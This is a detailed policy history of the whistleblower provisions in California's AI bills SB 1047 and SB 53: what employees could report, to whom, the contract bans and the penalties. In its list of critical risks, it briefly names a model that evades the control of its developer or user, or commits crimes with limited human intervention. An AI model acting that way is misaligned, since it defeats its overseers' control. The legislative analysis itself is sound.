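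An employee whose only complaint was a disagreement over a launch date would have had difficulty claiming this protection. The employee's fear had to be objectively reasonable and concern mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage caused in one of the listed ways, or harm of similar severity. But the bill did not define "mass casualties" or "unreasonable risk". Researchers disagree widely about how likely such disasters are, and a court would have had to decide whether an employee's estimate was reasonable, probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

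The definition of critical harm also became narrower over the summer. In June, it covered harm that a model "caused or enabled", but the final text covered only harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so an employee worried that a model gave instructions for making a weapon would have needed to consider whether the same instructions were already available online.

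Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supported the bill partly because of this section. He told The Markup that SB 1047 would have either prevented a 2022 test that Microsoft allegedly ran in India without the joint safety board's approval or led an employee to report it promptly.

He was probably wrong about that case. The privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify as covered models, so OpenAI would not have had a covered model in 2022 and the section would not have applied to it. The committee also thought GPT-4, the model some employees believed Microsoft had tested, was unlikely to be capable of causing a critical harm, so employees would have found the new ground for reporting hard to use. His argument works better for later, larger models. If a developer's protocol required a joint board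 to approve each release, skipping the board would have breached section 22603, and any employee could have reported it.

The safety duties would also have helped someone in the position of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI fired him over a memo about weak security. Section 22603 would have required reasonable protection against theft of a covered model, including by sophisticated attackers. An employee's memo to the board about poor security could then have counted as an internal report of a legal violation, which section 1102.5 protects.

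### Contracts and confidential information

The final text would have barred a developer from preventing a protected disclosure "through terms and conditions of employment", or from seeking to enforce such terms. This provision relates most closely to the OpenAI episode. Under it, a company could no longer have used a confidentiality agreement to stop an engineer from taking evidence of a dangerous model to the Attorney General.

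Former employees were less certain to benefit. The definition of "employee" named contractors, advisers and officers but not people who had left. A court might also have held that an agreement signed on departure is not a term of employment. Lawyers for a former employee could have argued that the legislature plainly meant to address agreements like OpenAI's, and that a ban on enforcing employment terms makes little sense if it ends on a worker's last day. This is a good argument, but Kokotajlo and others like him would have had to make it in court, whereas adding former employees to the definition would have settled the question.

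The section also did not protect public criticism. It would not have protected a former employee who called a company reckless in a newspaper interview, and it would have allowed a non-disparagement clause that exempted reports to the two state offices. Legislators had acted on the signatories' complaint about the law's focus on illegal activity but not on their request for freedom to speak publicly.

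The final section gave workers who disclosed trade secrets more protection than section 1102.5, because it had no exception for employers' rules that protect those secrets. It also no longer described its prohibitions as applications of section 1102.5. An engineer could apparently have shown the Attorney General unpublished test results or details of a training method if they indicated a severe danger.

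To balance this, the final text limited what the state could publish. Earlier versions let the Attorney General release a complaint without removing anything, but the final one required the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner to redact confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety if made public. They could also pass complaints to the governor. This arrangement was close to what Zvi Mowshowitz had wanted in June, and it met much of Joshua Achiam's objection that safety staff would release dangerous material on their own judgment.

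### Reports inside the company

The internal process also expanded to let employees report a violation of any law, or a developer's failure to tell its employees about known risks. The developer had to keep the reports and its responses for seven years. It also had to open the process to the staff of contractors and subcontractors who worked on covered models, with the same anonymity and protection from retaliation.

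Someone at a testing firm could therefore have reported a problem to the AI company without going through the firm's own managers, who might fear losing a client. The developer would have had to tell contractors' staff about this right. It could have met the notice rules either by posting a notice in every workplace and giving an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or by sending all employees a written notice each year and making sure they acknowledged it.

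The new protection for reports of lawful dangers did not clearly extend to this process. The ban on retaliation covered disclosures to the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner. Section 1102.5 protected internal reports, but only about violations of law. If nobody had broken a law, an employee who told a manager that a model was dangerous therefore had weaker protection than one who went directly to the state, even though most companies would rather hear about a problem first.

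### Weaker penalties

The penalty for retaliation shrank as the list of reportable subjects grew. The February print required the Attorney General to sue if the Attorney General had reasonable cause to believe that a developer was violating any part of the chapter. By April 16, the Attorney General could choose whether to sue. The court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The June 5 print based these percentages on the cost of computing power alone and ruled out the penalty for violations before 2026. Retaliating against a whistleblower violated the chapter, and by then a covered model was one that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offense would have exceeded $10 million.

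In the final text, penalties on that scale applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Other violations of the whistleblower section carried the Labor Code's penalty of up to $10,000. Wiener had agreed in June to restructure the bill's enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, and this change was probably part of the result. A court might never have imposed a penalty of millions on a company for dismissing one engineer, but the possibility would have given the company's lawyers a reason to stop the dismissal, which a $10,000 penalty would not have done.

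The $10,000 penalty applied only to conduct that would also violate the Labor Code, so a company that punished an employee for reporting a danger that was not illegal might have faced no civil penalty. The Attorney General could still have sought damages, punitive damages and an injunction.

Employees could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction themselves. The sentence granting this right referred to a violation of "this subdivision", but the prohibitions were in a different subdivision. A court would presumably have treated that as a drafting mistake. Employees who reported a violation of law could also sue for damages under section 1102.5, which the bill expressly preserved. The protection for reporting dangers that involved no violation of law went furthest beyond existing law, but it was the hardest to enforce because the bill gave those employees no clear right to sue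 for damages.

### How far the OpenAI episode explains the changes

The bill's original ban on retaliation, its anonymous process, and its coverage of contractors, unpaid advisers and officers came before May 17, so they cannot have been a response to the episode. Tech workers had been asking for stronger protection for years. As The Markup noted, Google employees spoke out in 2021 after the company fired the two leaders of its Ethical AI team. Ifeoma Ozoma, who wrote a handbook for tech whistleblowers, cosponsored the Silenced No More Act, a California law that lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

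The evidence for why the protections were expanded that summer is good, though partly circumstantial. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the privacy committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because industry insiders felt muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements. Since the bill had protected whistleblowers from the start, she must have meant the wider version. She justified going beyond known violations by saying that AI systems "may be capable of causing harms that we cannot yet predict". Her account is the most direct evidence available, and the timing and wording of the change fit it. The clause had not changed since April, Wiener agreed to expand it two weeks after the letter, and the new wording addressed the letter's complaint that existing laws "focus on illegal activity".

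Her committee also opened its June analysis by quoting the letter. The quoted paragraphs concern the dangers of AI and the companies' incentives to avoid oversight, and the committee used them to argue for the whole bill, so the quotation is only limited evidence that the letter influenced the whistleblower section. Wiener and the sponsors might eventually have widened that section without the letter, since any lawyer could have seen the gap in section 1102.5. But they had left the gap open through at least three rounds of amendments before May 17, and it was closed within about seven weeks of the first Vox report.

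### The companies and the final votes

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice attributed the industry's hostility mainly to the bill's liability provisions, telling The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". Opponents concentrated on parts of the bill other than the employee protections. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in April that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator complaining of "vague language", and Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to use and modify.

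The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower provisions, even in long letters to legislators. Google declined to comment on them. OpenAI replied that its own policy already protected employees' rights to raise issues, including with any government agency. None of this shows that the companies accepted the section, because a company trying to defeat a whole bill has little need to attack its whistleblower clause, and few would have wanted to be seen defending nondisclosure agreements that summer. Kokotajlo thought the bill did not go far enough. He still wanted independent experts to check employees' concerns, saying, "Sometimes the people who are worried will turn out to be wrong."

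On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file with amendments. Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators made several changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers. The final text omits that office and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state, which the startup founders had attacked. The main whistleblower protections remained. Employees could still go to either state office and report a danger that broke no law, even if their employment terms forbade it.

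August's changes may still have affected whistleblowers by weakening developers' safety duties. The June version required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required only that the developer take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. A company can take reasonable care and still produce a dangerous model, so an employee who reported one would have found it harder to show a breach. The employee could still have relied on the separate protection for reports of severe risk, which applied whether or not the developer had been careful.

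The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote in May to nine, but senators were voting on the whole bill, and the public campaign against it had mostly been about sections other than employee protection. The bill went to Governor Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29.

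## The veto and the first version of SB 53, September 2024 to May 2025

Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention whistleblowers, retaliation, nondisclosure agreements or CalCompute. Newsom mentions workers only to praise California's "diverse and motivated workforce" and to remark on AI disrupting jobs. He summarizes the bill as requiring safeguards from developers and the companies that supply their computing power, and creating a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee development.

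Bloomberg Law later reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had thought SB 1047 too burdensome for the AI industry. In his veto message, Newsom did warn about holding back innovation, but he wrote more about how the bill chose which models to regulate. He thought that selecting them by cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they did something trivial, without considering whether they handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wrote that any replacement should be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing and should keep pace with the technology.

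Newsom rejected some of the other arguments against the bill, agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. With the veto, his office announced an expert group to advise on frontier AI, which became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

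Newsom's complaint about small models applied only partly to the whistleblower section, which would have let employees of covered developers report a severe danger from an AI model of any size. The section could also have brought the state some of the evidence Newsom wanted, since employees often learn of a model's dangerous capabilities before outsiders do. Newsom's silence on the section doesn't show that he approved of it, since he may not have considered it, but it meant that Wiener could reintroduce the section without going against the veto message.

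### From one sentence to a bill

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored SB 1047, announced on the day of the veto that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Two of them, Encode Justice (by then usually called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, later sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project.

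SB 53 began as a placeholder. The January 7 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has no whistleblower clause and imposes no duties. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces its only operative sentence, which states the legislature's intent to pass a law to "establish safeguards" for frontier models and "build state capacity for the use of AI", and says the law might include the Working Group's findings.

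Wiener said he would produce a more detailed bill in about a month, according to KQED's *California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*. He did not want to wait for the Working Group's first recommendations, which were due in the summer, before introducing a bill, but he said he might add them later. He was talking to both supporters and critics of SB 1047 to see "if we can build more support". He said Anthropic still supported him, though the company declined to comment, and he would not name the other companies he was talking to.

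On February 27, Wiener used author's amendments, which need no committee hearing, to replace the sentence with a complete bill. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and bills, preserves the text. One half set up a consortium to plan CalCompute. The other added a chapter to the Labor Code called "Whistleblower Protections: Critical Risks in AI Foundation Models". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.)

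The Senate Governmental Organization Committee approved the bill 13 to 0 on March 25, with amendments printed on March 27. A comparison of AGORA's copy with that print, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), shows that the amendments changed only the CalCompute half of the bill, requiring the consortium to dissolve after delivering its report. The whistleblower chapter therefore stayed as Wiener had written it in February until late May.

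### Why Wiener kept these two parts

The whistleblower protections and CalCompute both came from the first version of SB 1047. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, his office promoted CalCompute as a way for startups, researchers and community groups to take part in developing large AI systems. Companies had mostly fought the bill's safety duties and its liability for harm, and Newsom had not criticized the whistleblower section or CalCompute. These two parts were probably the easiest to pass a second time, which fits Wiener's aim of building more support.

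Wiener gave a different reason in a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee included in its April analysis. He wrote that innovation depends on talented people having "the resources they need and the freedom to speak their minds". The bill would provide the resources through CalCompute and protect that freedom through its whistleblower chapter. He also argued that California had to lead because the new federal administration was removing protections against AI risks.

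Both halves of the bill were meant to help outsiders learn about AI models. The committee pointed out that AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, and that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate the models without inside information. Universities could not afford the necessary hardware. The committee quoted a March 2024 Washington Post article reporting that Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. Whistleblowers could reveal what the companies knew, and a public computing cluster would let independent researchers investigate for themselves.

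The bill's CalCompute provisions committed the state to very little. A consortium of 14 unpaid members would write a plan by January 1, 2027, covering the computing cluster's cost, its management and who could use it, and would try to place the cluster within the University of California. Even this work depended on the legislature funding it. The whistleblower chapter did not depend on funding, so it was the only part of the bill certain to have any effect.

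Dropping the rest of SB 1047 weakened the protections for whistleblowers. The spring versions of SB 53 did not require developers to write or follow a safety protocol, so they gave workers no new legal violations to report. The new chapter also had to include its own definition of every danger it covered.

### Critical risks and false statements

The February and March prints protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk". This meant a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing or deploying a foundation model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

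- someone creates and releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- a model, with limited human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it, provided the crime is one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence (helping or soliciting such a crime also counts);
- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

Parts of this definition were clearer or broader than SB 1047's. It set a number of deaths or serious injuries, so workers no longer had to guess what counted as "mass casualties". It covered cyberattacks on any target, whereas SB 1047 had specified critical infrastructure, and it made loss of control a separate category. The word "storing" was useful to anyone in Leopold Aschenbrenner's position, because a company that secures a dangerous model poorly creates a risk before releasing it. The definition also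 omitted SB 1047's exclusion for harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

In other respects the definition was narrower. The damage threshold doubled from $500 million to $1 billion, and SB 1047's category for other harms of similar severity was gone. The new chapter covered only foundation models, while SB 1047 had let employees report risks from any AI model. A model trained only on protein sequences might be very good at designing toxins and still not count, because the definition of a foundation model required broad training data and usefulness "across a wide range of contexts". Newsom had warned about smaller, specialized models, so on this point SB 53 moved further from his position.

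The chapter also protected employees who reported that a developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed critical risk. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 had provided for similar reports only through the company's internal process, while SB 53 let employees take them to the government. The text did not require the statement to be illegal or public, so a false assurance to a business partner or to the company's own staff might have counted.

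For the engineer whose managers released a model with its biological weapons tests half finished, this second ground would have mattered more than the first. An unfinished test does not show that a model is dangerous. Without other evidence, such as early results or a similar model's failure, the engineer would have had trouble arguing that there was reasonable cause to believe the release posed a critical risk. The engineer could have reported a false statement if the company had told anyone that the tests were complete. But if managers had said nothing, the engineer might have had no protection, whereas under SB 1047 the broken protocol would have been enough.

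### Which companies and workers the March print covered

The chapter applied to any "developer" that had trained at least one foundation model using computing power worth at least $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. Using cloud prices prevented a company with its own data centers from claiming that its training had cost less. The definition dropped SB 1047's second test, 10^26 computing operations, and relied on cost alone, although Newsom had criticized cost thresholds. It covered only companies that "had trained" such a model, so workers at a company still training its first one had no protection. It also did not specify the date for measuring prices. Because computing prices tend to fall, a company near the threshold could have argued that its model would now cost less than $100 million to train.

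The first version of SB 53 defined "employee" badly. The definition began with people who work "for wages or a salary under a contract of employment", but included unpaid advisers among them. It also covered corporate officers, and contractors and subcontractors who worked on "the risk of critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". SB 53 did not define these terms, which came from SB 1047. The drafters had evidently copied the passage from the old bill without adapting it.

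The definition of a contractor caused a more serious problem. It covered firms and their responsible managing officers, along with any supervisors, managers and officers whom the Labor Commissioner found personally responsible for a willful violation of the chapter. That wording suits a list of people to punish, and read literally, it protected a manager who had retaliated against a whistleblower but might not have protected a freelance tester who found a dangerous flaw. A court would probably have tried to read it more sensibly, but a tester could not have relied on that before speaking up. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis explains which companies and risks the bill covered but does not discuss the definition of an employee. The March version of the bill also did not mention former employees, who had been at the center of the OpenAI episode.

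### Where employees could report

Under the first version of SB 53, employees could report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 1047 would also have allowed reports to the Labor Commissioner, but SB 53 dropped that option. Adding federal authorities made sense for dangers such as biological weapons, which federal agencies are better equipped to assess. Employees could also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

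SB 1047 had not clearly protected internal reports of dangers that broke no law. The first version of SB 53 filled this gap by also protecting reports to colleagues. An engineer could raise such a danger with the head of safety first and still be protected, or go straight to the government.

The developer also had to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. Much of it came from SB 1047, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The quarterly reports meant that a manager could not keep a report from the board indefinitely. But the process covered only reports of critical risk, not false statements, and it no longer included SB 1047's requirement to keep records for seven years.

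An employee needed only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous reporting process, while the ban on retaliation protected only employees with reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported fear could report it anonymously, but might have had no protection if the company identified them.

Like SB 1047, the chapter had no exception for trade secrets. But the spring versions of SB 53 lacked the earlier bill's requirement that the state redact sensitive information before publishing a report, so companies had a legitimate reason for concern.

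### What an employee could win in court

Under SB 1047, someone punished for reporting a danger that broke no law would have had no clear right to sue for damages. SB 53 came closer to providing one by referring to civil actions "brought pursuant to this section", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee read as authorizing such suits. An employee who won could recover reasonable attorney's fees. The burden of proof shifted to the developer, as it does under section 1102.5.

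The rules on injunctions were the most detailed part of the remedies. An employee could ask a court for a temporary order before the case was decided, and needed to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred. The court had to consider the "chilling effect" on other employees who might want to report. An appeal would not have suspended the order, as appeals often do, so a company ordered to take an employee back might have had to do so throughout the appeal. It could still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

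SB 53's new chapter did not list damages among the remedies or set any civil penalty, not even one as small as SB 1047's $10,000. A court might still have awarded lost pay, but an employee's lawyer would have had to argue for it. A company's main financial risk was paying both sides' legal costs.

### The sponsors' letter

The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes at length from a letter in which the bill's three sponsors and other supporters argued that AI researchers and engineers will probably be the first to know if a product is seriously dangerous. The supporters wrote that companies' broad secrecy agreements and the lack of protection for reports of dangerous but legal conduct might keep those people from going to the government.

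The signatories of the "right to warn" letter had made the same two complaints in June 2024. The sponsors' letter is therefore the best documentary link between the events of 2024 and the text of SB 53, but the link rests only on shared arguments. Neither the quoted passage nor the committee's own argument for the bill mentions the "right to warn" letter or OpenAI's exit agreements. The passage names OpenAI only as one of four companies, with Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft, that already had internal reporting processes. The sponsors cited these processes to show that the bill would make "an emerging industry norm" compulsory. They may have thought it wiser to present the companies as partly compliant than to revive a scandal, especially while Wiener was trying to win over critics.

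The sponsors also made a case to employers for internal reporting. They argued that an anonymous process would alert companies to serious dangers earlier, often "without the government needing to get involved". Employees would go to the authorities if the company failed to deal with the problem. The "right to warn" signatories had proposed a similar sequence, but with disclosure to the public as the last step. The sponsors asked only for the right to go to the government, and the bill did not protect employees who talked to journalists. This made the bill much less vulnerable to the objection that employees would publish dangerous secrets on their own judgment.

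The sponsors described the new protection as "essentially the same" as the existing one for people who report violations of law, but extended to cover catastrophic risks and false statements about safety. That was fair for the burden of proof and the reporting channels, but it overstated the remedies, because the chapter specified neither damages nor a penalty.

The March print also did less about contracts than the letter implied. It barred developers from making, adopting or enforcing any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a protected report, but did not mention contracts. A court could reasonably have treated a nondisclosure agreement that every employee had to sign as a policy, but an agreement negotiated with one departing researcher would have been harder to describe that way. SB 1047's final text had expressly covered "terms and conditions of employment", so the sponsors'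 new bill was weaker than the old one on the problem they put first.

### No opposition, and a wider clause

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters, including the three sponsors, and reported receiving no opposition. The supporters were mostly AI safety and advocacy groups, such as Redwood Research and Oakland Privacy, and none built frontier models. On April 8 the committee approved the bill 13 to 0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, which is for bills that nobody is expected to contest.

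The bill probably drew no opposition because it required little of companies. It did not require testing, audits or safety protocols, and only a few developers had spent $100 million on computing power for one model. Some companies may also have been waiting for the Working Group. In July, after Wiener had added safety duties to the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected to the whistleblower protections too, including the coverage of contractors.

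The Senate Appropriations Committee put SB 53 on its suspense file on April 21 and released it with amendments on May 23, by 6 votes to 0. The amended text, which CalMatters reproduces, fixed several faults in the March print. Developers could no longer enter into a contract that prevented a protected report, or enforce an existing one. They also could not enter into a contract that prevented a report protected by section 1102.5. These changes addressed the agreements that the sponsors had complained about. Employees could now report to anyone with authority over them, so someone who told a line manager about a danger no longer had to show that the manager had the power to investigate it. The amendments also opened the internal process to reports of false statements.

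The drafters also rewrote the definition of "employee". They removed the requirement of wages or a salary, the terms left over from SB 1047 and the strange definition of a contractor. The amended text named independent contractors, freelancers and workers supplied by staffing firms, provided they were involved in assessing, managing or addressing critical risk, so a freelance tester doing that work now clearly qualified.

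A new provision covered outside organizations, such as testing firms, that helped a developer assess or manage critical risk. The developer could not use a contract to stop such an organization or its staff from reporting a critical risk or a false statement to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. However, the provision did not ban retaliation, so a developer could apparently have stopped hiring a firm that made a report. The firm could also have punished its own employee for reporting, because the chapter bound only developers. SB 1047 would also have bound developers' contractors and subcontractors.

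| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, February 27 and March 27 | SB 53, May 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers bound | Developers of covered models, and their contractors and subcontractors | Developers that have trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing power | Same as March |
| Contractors protected | Those who work on the risk of critical harm | Unclear, because of leftover and contradictory wording | Those who work on critical risk, including freelancers and staff from labor contractors |
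| What employees can report | Breaches of the bill's safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model | A critical risk from a foundation model, or false statements about managing critical risk | Same as March |
| Protected recipients | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The same, plus anyone with authority over the employee |
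| Agreements that block reports | Barred as "terms and conditions of employment" | Barred only if they count as a rule, regulation or policy | Contracts expressly barred |
| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000 in most cases | None specified | None specified |

The amendments also stated that the chapter did not limit section 1102.5 and that its remedies added to those in other state laws. An employee who reported a critical risk that also involved a violation of law could therefore claim damages under section 1102.5 as well. The change helped less when the reported danger broke no law. The definition of employee still did not include former employees.

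It is unclear who asked for these changes, since appropriations committees seldom explain their amendments. The sponsors are the most likely source, because the ban on restrictive contracts closely matched their letter. The wider clause did not lose the bill any votes. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, with three senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A year earlier, SB 1047 had passed the Senate 32 to 1.

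## The governor's expert report and the wider clause of July 2025

Three weeks after the Senate passed SB 53, the expert group that Governor Newsom had announced with his veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Only about a page of it dealt with whistleblowers, and SB 53 already did most of what that page discussed. The rest of the report mattered more, because Wiener used it in July to add transparency duties to the bill, and workers could then report breaches of those duties.

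Newsom had chosen three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. The contributors wrote in a personal capacity, and none listed an AI company as an employer. The outside reviewers included Lawrence Lessig, who had represented Daniel Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI staff, and Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the "right to warn" letter. The acknowledgments do not record what either advised.

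In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, a round of public comments and a final report by the following summer. The draft appeared on March 18, 2025, and the final report on June 17.

### The whistleblower passage

The group introduced the subject by citing the "right to warn" letter. It based its framework on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers many federal employees, and discussed the questions a legislature has to answer: who is eligible for protection, what they can report, whom they can tell, and how far existing laws already apply.

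Like the letter, it mainly argued that whistleblower laws tend to focus on violations of law. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its safety policy. This is almost the same as the case of the engineer who reports that biological weapons tests were only half finished. They wrote that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities", and that these might draw on the idea of "good faith" reporting in fields such as cybersecurity.

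The group did not define "good faith". In cybersecurity the phrase usually refers to the purpose of outside researchers who probe a system to get its flaws fixed. In whistleblower law it more often means an honest belief, which would protect more people than "reasonable cause to believe". A rule about purpose could leave some employees worse off, because companies would dispute the employees' motives, which are irrelevant under section 1102.5.

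The best evidence of how the March draft handled this is the set of comments that Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, sent the group on April 8. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, objected to the draft's reference to conduct that would "violate company policies". They feared that legislators would read it as a condition and protect employees only if the company had broken its own rules. A company with strict rules would then face more protected reports than a company with hardly any, which would give companies a reason not to write strict rules.

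They pointed out that existing laws protecting people who report lawful dangers set a threshold for how serious and how likely the danger must be. Federal employees, for example, can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That test comes from the same federal whistleblower law that the group used as its framework. The group probably meant the breach of policy only as an example, but Bullock and Arnold were right that the wording was ambiguous.

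They also asked the group to discuss section 1102.5, which the March draft did not mention, and to propose a secure government hotline or office with procedures for handling AI disclosures. The final report in June adopted none of the three suggestions. Its example still combines a risk with a breach of company policy, and its whistleblower passage still omits section 1102.5, which is strange in advice to California. On reporting procedures, the group kept a general sentence about the value of a clear process.

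### Contractors and other outsiders

In the final report, Bommasani and colleagues called it "a central question" whether protection should extend beyond employees to people such as contractors. They thought broader coverage might make companies more accountable but would cost more, because developers might need additional reporting channels and legal frameworks. They did not say which consideration should prevail. Bullock and Arnold's comments do not mention contractors, so we cannot tell from them whether the group was equally hesitant in March.

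The AI Whistleblower Initiative criticized this hesitation in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. It noted that the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive already covers suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and others who deal with a company professionally. It argued that most of the AI companies concerned already comply with the directive in Europe, so extending their reporting channels to the United States should be easy. This is a reasonable answer to the point about reporting channels, but it addresses the legal costs less well, since a company would also have to defend retaliation claims from people it never employed.

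The group was more definite about independent researchers who test AI models from outside. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and researchers who break them risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for a "safe harbor" from such threats, and the group supported the idea. The July version of SB 53 did not include a safe harbor, and a whistleblower clause protects people who already know about a problem rather than those looking for one.

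### Recommendations and options

Accounts differed on how strongly the group had recommended whistleblower protections. On the day the draft appeared, Encode (2025), one of SB 53's sponsors, welcomed what it called recommendations for them. CalMatters (2025) reported that the group had suggested lawmakers "consider" such protections. In June, Bloomberg Tax's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025) reported that the group had urged lawmakers to grant them.

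CalMatters described the report most accurately. The group clearly favored whistleblower protections in general, and listed them among the "key instruments to increase transparency". But it wrote that the report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", and it offered options on most details. It said legislators might consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law, and might draw on the idea of good faith. The AI Whistleblower Initiative overstated this when it credited the group with calling for both.

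The group also said in a footnote that it had deliberately left out enforcement and the effect of nondisclosure agreements, though it called both "essential considerations" in designing a whistleblower policy. The report therefore did not address the contracts at the center of the OpenAI episode.

### What SB 53 already contained

SB 53's whistleblower clause was in print on February 27, 19 days before the draft report, so it cannot have come from the report. Wiener could have heard the group's views privately before then, but so much of the clause came from SB 1047 that it can be explained without such a conversation. In April, Bullock and Arnold cited SB 53 to the group as an example of how to protect reports of dangers that don't break the law.

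The bill was also more specific than the report. It already required monthly updates for employees who used the internal process, while the AI Whistleblower Initiative complained that the group had recommended no deadlines. The bill already used a good-faith standard for internal reports and a reasonable-cause standard for protection against retaliation. The July version kept both, so the "good faith" suggestion did not change the bill.

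| | SB 53, February 27 | Working Group report, June 17 | SB 53, July 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers that break no law | Protected subject, if they amount to a critical risk | Legislators "may consider" broader protection | Protected subject, if they amount to a catastrophic risk |
| Breaches of a company's own safety protocol | Not covered as such | Example of what many existing laws miss | Covered, because following the protocol becomes a legal duty |
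| Contractors | Included, but badly defined | Open question | Included |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause; good faith for the internal process | "Good faith" offered as an idea | Same as February |
| Agreements that block reports | Not named | Deliberately left out | Barred, as they had been since May |

The row on safety protocols contains the main change that the report can help to explain.

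### The Assembly Judiciary Committee's review

Before that change, SB 53 went through the Assembly Judiciary Committee, whose *Agenda* (2025) for July 1 lists it as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". According to LegiScan, the committee approved the bill 12 to 0 without amendments.

The members were voting on the version that the Senate had passed, which had the clause as repaired in May and no safety duties. Wiener widened the clause through author's amendments on July 8, a week after the committee had finished with it. In 2024, SB 1047's wider section had appeared the day after the same committee's hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was the only policy committee that still had to hear the amended bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired it, also sat on the judiciary committee, so she had a close view of both versions.

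### The duties added on July 8

The July 8 version of the bill required "large developers" to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol, and to publish a transparency report with the results of their risk assessments no later than the release of each new model. It also required them to tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and barred them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they managed it. In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "light-touch approach" because a company would have to explain its safety practices but could largely choose them.

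The July version protected employees who reported that a large developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk or that the developer had violated these transparency requirements. The spring versions had protected reports of false statements separately. The July version covered those reports as violations of the transparency requirements, but only if the false statement was material.

For the engineer with the half-finished tests, this was the most useful amendment of the year. Under the May version, the engineer needed either evidence that the model was dangerous or a false statement by the company. Under the July version, the company had to publish its testing procedures and follow them. If it released the model without finishing the tests, it had failed to implement its protocol, and the engineer could report that without proving anything about the model. The company would also have had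 to publish the results of its risk assessment, and so either admit the gap or risk making a false statement.

The protection still depended on what the company had promised. A vague protocol gave employees little to report. A company could also change its protocol, and had 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Managers who wanted to skip a test might have claimed that they had changed the protocol before the release but had not yet published the new version. An engineer who did not know about such a change would probably still have had reasonable cause to report a breach, but might have had to show that in court.

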